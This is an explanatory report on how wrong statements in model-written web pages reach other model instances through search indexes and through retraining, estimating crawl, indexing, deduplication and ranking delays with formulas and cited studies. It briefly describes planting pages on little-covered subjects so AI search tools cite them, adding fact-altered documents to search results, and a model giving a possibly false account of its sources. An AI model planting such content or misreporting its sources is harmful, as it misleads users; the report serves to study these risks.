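# How fast model errors spread through search indexes and through retraining

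## The two routes and how to count the delay

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People publish a lot of what these models write, and some of it is wrong. A faulty output is a wrong statement or instruction that a model wrote and that ended up on the web. It can reach other running copies of the model by two routes. In the retrieval route, a copy finds the page with a search tool while working on a task. In the training route, a company collects the page and trains a later version of the model on it. Retrieval usually takes hours to weeks and training usually takes months, but each total consists of several separate waits with their own causes.

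### Instances, weights and context

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. The *Glossary* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides training into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and fine-tuning, which continues training on additional data so that the model picks up the patterns in that data. When training ends, the company copies the weights to many servers. An instance is one running copy, whether it answers questions in a chat or works as an agent that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps.

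Ordinary use does not change a model's weights. Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about language models, quoted Jason Clinton of Anthropic as saying that every server loads the same model file and that the file does not change once loaded. So a mistake that one instance makes at noon does not change the weights of an instance that starts at one o'clock.

Instances differ in their context, the text each one can read as it writes: the user's request, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results. Anthropic's glossary compares it to working memory. Anthropic's beginners' course *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* gives the limit for the company's current flagship models as a million tokens (word fragments), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, so a single web page fits easily.

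Replacing the text a model searches can change its answers without retraining. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) tested this by giving a model a searchable store of Wikipedia text and asking it who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. The model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 store and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 store. With the wrong year's store, accuracy was 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. Facts stored in a model's weights are harder to change because, according to *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026), revising them means retraining or rebuilding the part that holds them. However, *MeMo* (2026) points out that irrelevant or misleading passages can badly degrade what a retrieval system writes.

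### A wrong number on a how-to page

One invented example will serve for both routes. Someone asks an instance for a how-to page on setting up a database and posts the result on a company blog. The page gives the database's default connection limit, the number of connections it accepts at one time, as 500. The real default is 100. (The true figure comes from life: the manual of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, gives a typical default of 100 and notes that an administrator can set the limit only when the server starts.)

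Later, other people ask other instances to configure the same database. One instance relies on the figure of 500, so it leaves the limit alone and sets up an application to open up to 300 connections. The application works until a busy day, when the database refuses every connection past the hundredth. The harm may therefore appear long after the error has spread, and dating the spread from the first outage will overstate the delay.

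### From the page to another instance's context

After a page is published, a search engine has to find its address, because the web has no central register of pages. According to Google's guide to its search engine, Google usually finds new pages by following links from pages it already knows or by reading a list that the site owner submits. A crawler, an automated program that downloads pages, may then visit the address. An algorithm determines which sites the crawler visits, how often, and how many pages it takes from each.

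Next, the search engine analyses the downloaded text and may store it in the index, the searchable record it uses to answer queries. During this step, Google groups pages with similar content and picks one to represent the group, so a copy of the how-to page on a second site may never appear under its own address. When a query arrives, the engine ranks the matching pages. Google does not guarantee that a page will get through any of these stages.

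A model may never read a faulty page, even one near the top of the ranking. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a model with the search tool can search or not, depending on the request. If it searches, it can then open a page and look for particular text inside it. An instance that answers from its weights that the limit is 100 never sees the faulty page. Exposure occurs when an instance searches, opens the page and reads "500", which puts the faulty text in its context. Adoption is a further step, in which the instance repeats the figure or acts on it.

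A live fetch avoids most of these waits. If a user pastes the page's address into a chat, the instance can read the page directly from the blog's server, without waiting for it to be discovered or indexed. OpenAI uses one agent for these visits (ChatGPT-User) and another for its search results (OAI-SearchBot), and Anthropic has the same division with Claude-User and Claude-SearchBot. Developers can turn off live fetching in OpenAI's tool with a setting that limits it to indexed pages and cached pages, which are stored copies served in place of fresh ones.

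### From the page into a later model's weights

The training route can begin with the same download as the search route. OpenAI has a separate crawler, GPTBot, for pages that may go into training, but if a site allows both GPTBot and the search crawler, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. Site owners can also allow one and block the other. The how-to page could then appear in search results for years without becoming eligible for training through GPTBot, or the reverse.

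After collection, the company filters out duplicates and pages it judges poor. It then trains the model on the remaining text, of which the how-to page is a tiny part. Training data has a cutoff, a date after which it contains little or nothing, and a page that misses the cutoff has to wait for the next model or a later round of fine-tuning. The next delay is the release lag, the time between the cutoff and the model's public release, which the company spends on training, further tuning and tests. Finally, people have to start using the new model before an instance asked to configure the database can produce "500" without a search.

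The model may well not reproduce the wrong figure, because its training data probably also contains the official manual and many correct pages that repeat it. But if the wrong figure does appear in an answer, it is harder to trace than on the retrieval route, because a model that answers from its weights cannot attribute the answer to a particular training document (Druck and Smith, 2026, *RAG Collapse*).

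### Three places to stop the clock

The delay runs from publication, rather than from when the instance writes the page, because a draft can sit in a folder for a month without spreading any errors. The end point depends on what one wants to know.

First exposure is the earliest point at which to stop counting the delay. On the retrieval route, it occurs when the text enters some instance's context. On the training route, it occurs when the text enters a model's training data, which may be months before anyone can query that model. First adoption comes later or not at all. The last option is to count until the error affects a stated share of relevant sessions, which requires specifying both the share and which sessions are relevant, for instance a tenth of all sessions in which an instance configures this database.

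Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) show in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* how much exposure and adoption can differ. They took 1,000 questions with ten web documents each and added AI-written documents one at a time, up to twenty per question. They then measured the added documents' share of the top ten search results (exposure) and of the answering model's citations (adoption).

| Added documents | Share of all documents | Share of top ten results | Share of citations |
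|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent articles synthesised from the real results | 67% | 81% | 87% |
| Articles with facts deliberately altered | 50% | 24% | 0.1% |
| Articles with facts deliberately altered | 67% | 19% | 0.5% |

These figures are for BM25, a standard method that ranks pages by matching words. The model cited the fluent articles even more often than their place in the results would suggest and almost ignored the altered ones. The how-to page falls between the two because it is a competent article with one wrong number, and the experiment does not show which kind an instance would treat it as. An instance can also adopt a number from a page it never cites, and according to OpenAI's documentation, its tool often consults more sources than the answer cites.

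The measured delay depends on which event stops the clock, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose the how-to page first enters an instance's context on day 7, one relevant session a day reads it from then on, and each of those sessions has a one in five chance of adopting the figure. A clock that stops when the page first enters context gives a delay of seven days. The first adoption takes five exposed sessions on average, so a clock that stops there gives an average delay of eleven days. If the page never gets into more than 30% of relevant sessions, the affected share cannot rise above 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%, so a clock set to stop at 10% never stops.

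On the training route, every instance of the new model loads the same weights, so the affected share grows as fast as users switch to it. If half of the relevant sessions use the new model and it gives the wrong figure in one answer out of ten, the error affects 5% of all relevant sessions.

### Adding up the stages

When stages follow one another, their delays add:

T(first exposure) = discovery + crawling + indexing + wait for a query that ranks the page high enough + reading

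The average delays of the stages also add up to the average total delay, even if slow crawling tends to go with slow indexing. Medians don't always add up this way. Adding the slowest plausible delay for every stage gives a total that will seldom occur, unless the stages tend to be slow together.

Several paths may also run side by side. Two search engines may each crawl the blog while a user somewhere pastes its address into a chat. The quickest path then sets the first arrival:

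T(first) = min(T(engine A), T(engine B), T(live fetch))

If two crawlers visit independently and at random, each with an average wait of ten days, the average wait for whichever comes first is five days. Adding more search tools therefore makes first exposure earlier, even if none of the tools gets faster. But the shortest wait determines only the first exposure. An estimate of the share of sessions affected must also include the slower paths, weighted by how many sessions use each.

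Some pages never reach an instance. Suppose the crawler visits 90% of pages like this one, 60% of those enter the index, and 20% of those rank high enough for an instance to read them. Then about 11% of the pages reach an instance (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2). The other 89% have no delay to measure, so an average delay covers only the pages that arrive, and it means little without the fraction that do.

If an instance that adopts the figure then publishes it in a new page, the error has completed one cycle. The cycle time is the time between the two publications, including the wait for somebody to post the new page.

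### Speed, reach and persistence

Speed is how soon the error arrives, reach is how many sessions it affects, and persistence is how long it keeps having an effect after someone corrects the original page. A fast route can have little reach or persistence. A pasted link can bring the wrong limit into an instance's context within a minute of publication, but affect only one session and leave nothing behind when that session ends. Training takes far longer to spread the error, but the error can then appear in any session with the new model until the company changes or retires those weights.

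Retrieval can also have lasting effects. Anthropic's course describes written memory, a feature in which an instance saves a note that a later instance reads at the start of the next conversation. A note reading "default limit is 500" remains even if the page it came from is changed or removed, as does a configuration file that an instance wrote using that limit.

The usual measure of how far an error spreads from page to page is the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new faulty publications that one faulty publication causes. The error multiplies if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1, whatever the cycle time.

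### What "the same model" covers

Other instances of "the same model" can mean instances with identical weights, instances of another version in the same family, or, loosely, models from another maker. Any of these can read the blog through the retrieval route if they have a search tool. The training route reaches only models with different weights, whether a successor or a competitor's product, because a model's weights change when it is trained on the page.

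Adoption may still be quicker when the reader and writer are the same model. Druck and Smith ran simulations in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered questions from web references. Each model turned its answer into an article, which was then among its references in the next round. The models cited their own articles more often than the articles' share of the references would predict, and this preference remained after controlling for quality. In one set of questions asking for comparisons, such as the best products or places, the share of questions for which all ten answers named the same items rose from about 3% to 23% after one self-written article replaced a reference. Druck and Smith left out factual questions with one right answer, so the result is only indirect evidence about facts such as a connection limit. Models from different makers can also influence one another.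 Druck and Smith cite simulations by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which different models that shared one store of documents grew more alike over time.

Identical weights also make spread harder to measure. Two instances with the same flaw in their weights can both write "500" without either having read the other's page, and the time between the two pages can be mistaken for a delay in spread. Counting a case on the retrieval route therefore requires some sign that the later instance read the earlier page, such as a citation or a log of the pages it opened.

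## Estimating the wait for crawling and indexing

A crawler must download a new page before the search engine can add it to the index. The wait for the crawler is usually longer than the wait for indexing. It depends on how often the crawler visits pages that link to the new one, which may be several times a day or once every few months.

### How a crawler finds a new page

Google says its crawlers find the vast majority of the pages in its results without anyone submitting them. Typically, the crawler returns to a hub page, such as a blog's front page or a category page, and follows a new link. The company blog's front page would probably link to the how-to page with the wrong connection limit as soon as someone posted it, so the wait depends on when the crawler next visits the front page. If nothing links to a page, the crawler may never find it this way.

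A sitemap, the list of addresses that a site owner can submit, helps crawlers find pages that have few links to them, but the crawler still has to read the file first. Google's *Optimize your crawl budget*, a guide for owners of large sites, says that Google reads sitemaps regularly but gives no interval.

A site can also use IndexNow, an open protocol, to notify search engines as soon as it adds, changes or deletes a page. IndexNow's developers say that without such a notice, engines can take days to weeks to discover a change. The site sends the page's address to one participating engine, which passes it on to the others, and a key file proves that the sender controls the site. IndexNow's *FAQ* lists Amazon, Bing, Naver, Seznam.cz, Yandex and Yep as recipients. Google is not listed, so Bing may receive the how-to page's address at once while Google has yet to find the page. Popular publishing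 software such as WordPress and Wix can send the notices automatically, either directly or through plugins.

A notice speeds up only the discovery of a page. The engine still applies its crawl quota, schedule and quality checks before it downloads the page, and it may decide not to index it. Even so, half of the newly indexed pages that people clicked in Bing's results had come through the protocol, according to *IndexNow*, Madhavan's slides for a 2025 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. This figure leaves out new pages that nobody clicked, so the share for all new pages could be quite different. Madhavan, a product manager at Bing, described ordinary crawling as "smart" guessing and said that it works worst on the billions of pages that rarely change.

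### Why a busy site gets more visits

According to Google's crawl budget guide, how often Google crawls a site depends on the load its server can bear and Google's demand for its pages. Every site starts with the same conservative load limit, which rises if the server responds well and there is demand for more crawling. Demand depends on the site's size, how often it changes, and the quality, relevance and popularity of its pages. A new personal site has little demand, so a faster server would do little to increase crawling.

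Google's John Mueller, quoted in Search Engine Journal, distinguished refresh crawls, which revisit known pages, from discovery crawls, which fetch new ones. He said Google might refresh a homepage once a day or every couple of hours, then send a discovery crawl to any new links. Pages that seldom change get fewer visits. *Google Recrawls URLs At Different Rates* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2024) reports a 2024 post in which Mueller said Google recrawls URLs anywhere from several times a day to once every few months.

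News sites, large forums and code hosts publish new pages all day and attract many links, so crawlers are likely to visit them often. A wrong answer on a busy forum will probably be crawled sooner than the same text on a week-old personal site, even if its author joined the forum that morning. Google gives each hostname its own crawl budget, so a blog at its own subdomain of a large hosting service doesn't share the budget of the service's main site.

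### From the visit interval to the average wait

Suppose a crawler visits the blog's front page at a fixed interval I, and the blog publishes at times unrelated to the crawler's schedule. The wait for the next visit is then equally likely to be any length between zero and I, so the mean wait is I/2. This is 12 hours if the crawler visits daily and about 15 days if it visits monthly.

Visits may instead come at random. In a Poisson process, the standard model of random events, the chance of a visit in the next hour does not depend on when the last one was. If the average gap between visits is I, the mean wait is also I, or 24 hours for daily visits and 30 days for monthly ones. This is twice the mean wait for evenly spaced visits, because the gaps vary in length and a page is more likely to be published during a long gap than a short one.

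Both results follow from one formula:

mean wait = (mean of the squared gaps) / (2 × mean gap)

The formula also works for unevenly spaced visits. Suppose a crawler makes ten visits in 30 days, with nine gaps of one day and one gap of 21 days. The mean gap is three days and the mean squared gap is 45, so the mean wait is 45/6, or 7.5 days. If the ten visits were evenly spaced, the mean wait would be 1.5 days.

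| Average gap between visits | Mean wait, evenly spaced visits | Mean wait, random visits | 90% of waits are shorter than (random visits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4.6 hours |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 24 hours | 2.3 days |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 69 days |

Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999), in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, reached the same limits from a related problem, how far out of date a search engine's copies become between visits. They defined the age of a copy as zero while it matches the live page, and otherwise as the time since the live page changed. If a page changes r times, on average, per visit interval, the average age of its copy is:

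fixed interval: I × (1/2 − 1/r + (1 − e^(−r))/r²)

random visits: I × r/(1 + r)

For a page that changes constantly, such as a news site's front page, r is large and the two formulas approach I/2 and I. The copy goes out of date almost as soon as the crawler leaves, so its age is close to the time since the last visit. Averaged over all moments, the time since the last visit equals the time until the next one.

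They also considered a crawler that covers a whole site every round but in a changing order, because it starts at the front page and follows whatever links it finds. With daily rounds, two consecutive visits to the same page can be minutes apart or nearly two days apart. The average age of a constantly changing page approaches 7/12 of I, or 14 hours, which is only slightly worse than with a fixed order.

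Cho and Garcia-Molina modeled page changes as a Poisson process and checked the model against more than four months of data from 270 sites. The Poisson process remains the most standard assumption for page changes and users' requests, according to *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025). Crawler visits are scheduled by a search engine, so they are unlikely to be either purely random or perfectly even. A reasonable estimate of the wait is between I/2 and I as long as the visits don't bunch together, which a site owner can check in the server log.

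### From download to index

The second wait was once much longer. Cho and Garcia-Molina cited a 1990s study in which popular search engines took up to six months to index a new page, counting both crawling and processing. *Large-scale Incremental Processing Using Distributed Transactions and Notifications*, a 2010 paper by two Google engineers, Peng and Dabek, described how Google had shortened the processing.

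Google's old system worked in batches. Each day it crawled several billion documents and ran them, along with everything it had already stored, through a series of 100 processing jobs. It had to reprocess the old pages because a new page can change their records, for instance by linking to them. As a result, each document took two to three days to process before it could appear in search results. Google's *Our new search index* (2010) reports a longer interval for the main layer of the old index, which Google updated every couple of weeks.

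The replacement, Percolator, changes only the records that a new page affects. Google used it to build its Caffeine index, which processes each document as the crawler fetches it. Peng and Dabek reported that the median document moved through Caffeine over 100 times faster than through the old system. If the old time was two to three days, the new one was under about 45 minutes.

One of their tests, which used 240 machines to group duplicate pages in a collection of a billion documents, shows why batches are slow. A full batch pass took about 20 minutes, so a newly crawled document waited ten minutes on average for the previous pass to finish, then 20 minutes for its own. Percolator took two seconds on average. The ten-minute wait is again I/2, where I is now the time between batches instead of visits.

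Yet the average age of the documents in Google's results fell by only about half, because that age includes the wait for the crawler. If removing nearly all of a two-to-three-day processing delay halved the total, the wait for the crawler must also have been about two to three days. This rough estimate is for pages that appeared in results in 2010, and pages that nobody searched for may have waited much longer. Faster processing could not remove the wait for the crawler, which is the part of the delay to estimate for most new pages today.

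### Google's stated times and same-day cases

Google tells site owners that crawling can take from a few days to a few weeks, a range it kept when it updated the guidance in December 2025. Owners can request a crawl of a particular page, but there is a quota, and repeating the request doesn't speed up the crawl. A request also doesn't guarantee that the page will appear in search results quickly, or at all, because Google prioritizes content it considers useful and high-quality. Google's *Page indexing report*, a help page for its reporting tool, gives a slightly more optimistic estimate, that crawling and indexing of a new page or site can take a week or so to start.

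Some pages wait less than a day. Google tells site owners that they don't need to read its crawl budget guide if their pages are crawled on the day they are published, which suggests that same-day crawling is normal for many sites. The longer range is meant for all site owners, including those with new or little-known sites.

Waits can vary widely even within a single site. If visits are random and ten days apart on average, about 10% of new pages will get a visit within a day and about 5% will wait more than 30 days. One fast case is therefore weak evidence about the average. Fast cases also tend to come from busy hosts. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI search tool cited posts on public platforms within an hour, while a self-hosted WordPress site went a week without a citation.

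### Measurements of new pages

The largest recent measurement is IndexCheckr's *Google Indexing Study*, which covered 16 million pages and found an average wait of 27.4 days, with 14% of pages indexed within the first week. IndexCheckr sells a tool for checking whether Google has indexed a page, and the study measured each wait from when the tool began tracking the page. That may have been some time after publication, so the true waits could be longer. But the tool's customers probably have more trouble with indexing than most people, which would push the average up. The figure is therefore better evidence that waits of several weeks are common than of the average for the whole web.

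A later IndexCheckr study of 5,498 pages found that Google had indexed 69% of both the AI-written and the human-written pages. Sites that consisted almost entirely of AI text had only 45% of their pages indexed on average. A model-written how-to page on an ordinary company blog should therefore have about the same chance of being indexed as the blog's other pages.

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published pages about little-covered subjects on three kinds of site: old domains that search engines index automatically, new domains that the researchers submitted by hand, and new domains that they left for crawlers to find. Three AI models with web search used, cited or listed the pages in 31% of all tests, or 42.3% when the domains left to crawlers are excluded. Pages on those domains therefore did worse than the rest, and some may not have been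 in any index when the models searched.

*How Fast Do LLMs Learn New Facts?*, by the content agency Express Writers, tracks one page of facts about the firm's ownership, which it published in mid-2026. The page first appeared in someone's Google results 16 days after publication. Indexing took at most that long and may have been faster, since a page can be indexed before anyone runs a search that matches it. Six weeks after publication, Google had crawled the firm's homepage that same day but had last crawled the new page about 27 days earlier, so the homepage's crawl date was a poor guide to how recently Google had crawled the new page.

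### Whose index the tool searches

Each of these figures is for one index, usually Google's, and an AI assistant's search tool may use a different one. In *Confirmed*, the search consultant Aleyda Solís describes following one new page through several indexes in July 2025. The page, on her site LearningAISearch.com, listed four generators for llms.txt files (files that describe a site for language models). The homepage and menus linked to it, but she did not submit it to any search engine. She then asked about the page by its URL.

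ChatGPT, with web search on, could not find the page. Neither Google nor Bing had indexed it, but Gemini, Google's assistant, answered correctly by fetching it live. Solís then submitted the page to both search engines. In less than an hour, Google's reporting tool showed it as indexed, but it did not yet appear in Google's results, and ChatGPT still could not find it. A few hours later, the page appeared in Google's results, and ChatGPT could answer but named only one of the four generators. The answer's text matched the snippet, the short preview under a Google result, and Bing still had not indexed the page.

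ChatGPT told Solís that it had used a cached snippet, but this is weak evidence because a model can give a false account of its sources. The matching text and the timing are stronger evidence that ChatGPT was using Google's results, directly or through some intermediary. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Uses Google For Back-Up Answers, Test Confirms* described Google as a fallback for pages missing from Bing. Solís's update of 25 July makes that less certain, because Bing had indexed the page by then and ChatGPT's answer still matched another Google snippet. However, Bing showed the page for only one form of search, so it may still have been missing from most of Bing's results.

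The test covered only one page on one site, but it shows that measuring the wait up to the date an engine reports a page as indexed can underestimate it, since ChatGPT's answer changed only after the page appeared in results. The few hours are also a best case, because Solís had submitted the page and asked for it by its URL. An ordinary question about llms.txt generators might not have turned up the page until much later.

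Other assistants also depend on an index that another company runs. Microsoft's *The AI Performance dashboard* (2026), a post for advertisers, claims that the company's grounding, the web text it supplies for a model to answer from, powers nearly every major AI assistant. Microsoft sells such a service to developers as Web IQ, built on Bing's search infrastructure, and says that it completes 95% of requests within 164 milliseconds. The lookup therefore adds almost nothing to the delay. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) cites a report that Anthropic's Claude appears to use Brave, a smaller search engine, for web search.

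OpenAI and Anthropic also run search crawlers, and a site owner can see in the server log how often each one visits. Express Writers found that AI-related agents made about 4.5 times as many requests to its site as Google's crawler did over nine days in July 2026. The AI count includes training crawlers and visits triggered by users as well as search crawlers, so it doesn't show that AI companies find new pages sooner.

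### An estimate for the how-to page

Suppose Google's crawler visits the company blog's front page once a day and takes another day on average to follow the new link, and indexing then takes an hour. The wait for the front-page visit averages 12 to 24 hours, so the page enters the index after about one and a half to two days. For a new personal site that the crawler visits monthly, the same calculation gives 16 to 31 days. A tool that searches Bing needs a separate estimate, which leaves out the wait for the front-page visit if the blog sends IndexNow notices.

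These averages apply only to pages that do enter the index. If q is the share that eventually does, and visits are random, the share of such pages in the index t days after publication is roughly:

q × (1 − e^(−t/I))

This ignores the shorter waits after the crawler finds the link. If we use IndexCheckr's 69% for q, the site with daily visits has nearly all of that 69% of its pages in the index after a week. The personal site, with monthly visits, has 44% of its pages in the index after 30 days and 66% after 90. If the personal site is almost entirely AI text, q falls to 45%, and only 28% of its pages are in the index after 30 days.

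## Estimating the delay from duplicate removal and ranking

A page in the index can spread an error only after a search returns it and a model instance reads it. Before that, the search engine sets aside near-copies of pages it already has and ranks the rest. Duplicate removal takes almost no time, but it can keep a page out of the results. Ranking can add a few hours to several months, depending mainly on how often people ask a question the page answers and how many other pages answer it.

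### How search engines find near-duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find with a checksum, a short code that a program computes from the text, because identical texts have identical codes. A copy with a different date or advertisement has a different code, so near-copies need another method. Broder, Glassman and colleagues, in *Syntactic Clustering of the Web* (1997), compared pages by their overlapping word sequences, which they called shingles. They counted each distinct sequence once and defined the resemblance of two pages as:

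resemblance = (sequences in both pages) / (sequences in either page)

"The default connection limit is 500 per server" and "The default connection limit is 500 per machine" each have six three-word sequences, and only the last one differs. They therefore share five of seven distinct sequences, a resemblance of 0.71. "Each server accepts 500 connections by default" makes the same false claim but shares no three-word sequence with either, so its resemblance to both is zero.

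A wrong number counts the same as any other word in this measure. Suppose an 800-word page never repeats a three-word sequence, and someone changes a number in the middle from 100 to 500. Three of the page's 798 sequences change, so the resemblance between the two versions is 795/801, or 0.99. If the how-to page copied the official manual word for word except for the connection limit, a search engine would probably treat it as a duplicate of the manual.

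Broder and colleagues tested their method on 30 million pages. Comparing every pair would have taken about a quadrillion comparisons, so they kept a small sample of each page's sequences and compared the samples. MinHash, a technique based on this idea, turns every sequence into an effectively random number and keeps only the smallest number for each page. In the example, each of the seven sequences is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two sentences have the same smallest number only if the smallest of all seven belongs to one of the five sequences they share, so the chance of a match is 5/7, which equals their resemblance. If the engine repeats this with 100 different sets of random numbers, about 71 of the 100 smallest numbers will match.

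The 1997 test used ten-word sequences and counted pages as similar if their resemblance was above 50%. About 41% of the pages fell into a cluster with at least one other page. Because the sequences are long, a rewrite can easily avoid detection without being meant to. If a model changes every tenth word of a page, no ten-word sequence stays intact.

Google researchers later tried SimHash, which reduces a page to a fingerprint of 64 bits (ones and zeros). It gives each word or phrase a weight and its own pattern of 64 bits. At each of the 64 positions, it adds the weight if the bit is one and subtracts it if the bit is zero. The fingerprint has a one wherever the total is positive. Changing a few words rarely changes the sign of a total, so similar pages get similar fingerprints. Manku, Jain and Das Sarma (2007), in *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling*, tested this on 8 billion pages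 and counted two pages as near-duplicates if their fingerprints differed in at most three bits. About a quarter of the pairs it flagged were not near-duplicates, and it missed about a quarter of the real ones in their sample.

SimHash depends less on word order than shingles do, so it should catch some rearranged sentences that shingles miss. It would probably still miss a thorough rewrite with different vocabulary. Manku and colleagues designed the check to take a few milliseconds per page, which is negligible compared with the wait for the crawler.

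### Which copy appears in the results

Google groups similar pages by removing each page's navigation and footer and comparing checksums of the main content, as Gary Illyes of Google explained in a podcast quoted by Search Engine Journal. It chooses the page it judges most complete and useful to represent the group and crawls the others less often, according to Google's *What is canonicalization*. Google's *Fix canonicalization issues* warns that Google occasionally chooses a page from another site that copied the content without permission.

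According to Bing's *Does Duplicate Content Hurt SEO and AI Search Visibility?* (2025), AI search tools similarly group near-identical pages and choose one, which may be an outdated version.

Fifty exact copies of the how-to page are therefore likely to produce one search result. Copying can still shorten the delay if a copy is on a site that crawlers visit sooner or that ranks higher. But if fifty people each ask a model for a how-to page, and the model makes the same mistake in different words each time, duplicate removal may keep all fifty pages. Google generally shows no more than two results from one site, so the different wording matters most when the pages are on different sites.

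For most pages, duplicate removal either adds no delay or keeps the page out of search results. But if a page starts as a copy and later changes, Google may keep it in its old group of duplicates for up to two weeks after the change, or less if the new text is clearly different. If the company blog first republished the official manual and later rewrote its copy with the wrong limit, the estimate should allow for those two weeks.

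### From ranking to a waiting time

Suppose n relevant sessions take place each day, meaning sessions in which an instance has to configure this database. The instance searches the web in a share s of them. It reads the faulty page in a share k of the sessions with a search, and it adopts the error in a share a of the sessions in which it reads the page. The chance that any one session leads to adoption is s × k × a, so the first adoption takes 1/(s × k × a) sessions on average. At n sessions a day, this gives:

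mean wait for first adoption = 1/(n × s × k × a) days

Leaving out *a* gives the mean wait for first exposure. This wait is measured from when the page enters the index, so the total delay also includes the waits for crawling and indexing.

The inputs in this table are invented, with s = 0.5 and a = 0.3 throughout. The last column assumes that sessions arrive at random.

| Relevant sessions a day (n) | Share of searches that lead to the page (k) | Mean wait for first exposure | Mean wait for first adoption | 90% of first adoptions come within |
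|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 2.4 hours | 8 hours | 18 hours |
| 10 | 0.02 | 10 days | 33 days | 77 days |
| 10 | 0.8 | 6 hours | 20 hours | 46 hours |

A page that ranks badly for a popular question can spread an error sooner than a page that ranks well for a rare one. Because all four inputs are multiplied together, overestimating any one of them tenfold makes the estimated wait ten times too short.

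Rewordings shorten the wait by raising k. If ten exact copies collapse into one result, k stays at 0.02, and the mean wait at ten sessions a day is still 33 days. Ten rewordings that each have a k of 0.02 raise the total to about 0.2, as long as they don't push one another out of the results, and the mean wait falls to about 3.3 days.

Of the four inputs, k is the easiest for an outsider to test. One can ask a search tool a hundred realistic questions and count how often it opens or cites the page. If it never does, k is probably below 3%, but not necessarily zero. With 1,000 sessions a day, even a k of 0.1% gives a first adoption in about a week.

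### Relevance and reputation

Many search systems rank in two stages. A fast method such as BM25 collects candidates from the whole index, and a slower model, called a reranker, reorders the best of them. Google says its systems compare a query with a page by concept as well as by wording, and can evaluate a passage separately from the rest of the page. They also use links between pages and some signals about the whole site. A good site-wide record helps a new page but doesn't guarantee a high rank.

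AI answers take most of their references from a small number of sites. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) collected 7,583 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its results. Over 40 days, the 100 most cited hostnames received 57% of all references, while 56% of the cited hostnames appeared only once. The company blog is likely to be one of the rarely cited sites, so for a common question a k of 0.02 may be too high.

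### The advantage of a recent date

Google boosts newer pages only for queries where people would expect fresh results. After an earthquake, for example, a search for "earthquake" may return news instead of advice on preparing for one. A search for a database's default connection limit doesn't call for fresh results, so the how-to page would probably get little boost unless the query is about a newly released version.

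A language model used as a reranker may favor newer pages more broadly. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models rank 100 passages for each query, then rank them again with an invented publication date added to each passage. The last-place passage was dated 2025, and each place above it was dated one year earlier, back to 1926 for the top passage. All seven models moved passages with later dates up. The average date in the top ten shifted later by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the set of queries. Because each year corresponds to one place, the passages in the new top ten had first ranked an average of 0.8 to 4.8 places lower than those in the original top ten.

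Larger models were less affected, and all seven models date from 2024 or earlier. The dates used in the experiment also spanned a century, so it does not show how much a page gains from being three weeks old rather than three years old.

*What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that the median age of pages cited by live systems ranged from 5.1 months for Claude to 8.0 months for ChatGPT. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports that 32% of cited pages with a known date were less than 30 days old, rising to 61% for time-sensitive queries. These figures show that AI search tools often cite pages within a month of publication. They don't measure the delay before a page is first cited, because a page first cited within a day may still be cited years later, which adds many old citations to the data.

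A temporary boost can matter more than its length suggests. Suppose there are ten relevant sessions a day and k is 0.1 for the first three days, then 0.01. With s and a as before, the boost raises the chance of an adoption in the first three days from 4% to 36% and cuts the mean wait from 67 days to 45. If the error is adopted at all in such a case, this may well happen in the first few days. Otherwise the wait can be long.

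### Whether rankers favor model-written text

In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared 13 neural retrievers, which match queries and passages by meaning, on 14 datasets. They gave the retrievers two versions of each passage, one written by a person and one by a language model. Five of the retrievers had been trained on examples that people had labeled as relevant or not, and these five favored the model-written version in nearly every test. The other eight had mixed preferences.

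To test whether the labels were the cause, Huang and colleagues trained three of the eight on a large labeled dataset, and all three shifted toward model-written text. This is probably because the passages people label as relevant tend to have more predictable and more specific wording than the rest, as does model-written text. A retriever that learns to rank such wording higher will also rank model-written text higher. Length did not explain the result, since the preference remained when the model-written passages were longer.

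Ranking by word matching has no such consistent preference, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025). The effect on a particular search tool therefore depends on its ranking method, which outsiders often don't know.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to four AI search tools and ran the cited pages they could read through a detector of AI-written text, which flagged about 16% of them. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The true shares may be higher, because the detector missed almost a third of the articles in a test set from sites known for AI-written news. The figures don't show whether the tools cite AI-written pages disproportionately, because nobody knows what share of the available pages was AI-written.

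*User First Intelligence* (2026) describes a study that gives better evidence of a preference. Kakimov and colleagues found that Google's AI Overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after they controlled for search rank. The system chooses which results to cite after ranking them, so this preference would add to any advantage in the ranking itself.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

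None of these tests separates correct model-written pages from incorrect ones. Yu and colleagues came closer in the experiment that added AI-written documents to ten real search results per question. They compared BM25 with a reranker built on GPT-5-nano, the small language model that also wrote the added documents.

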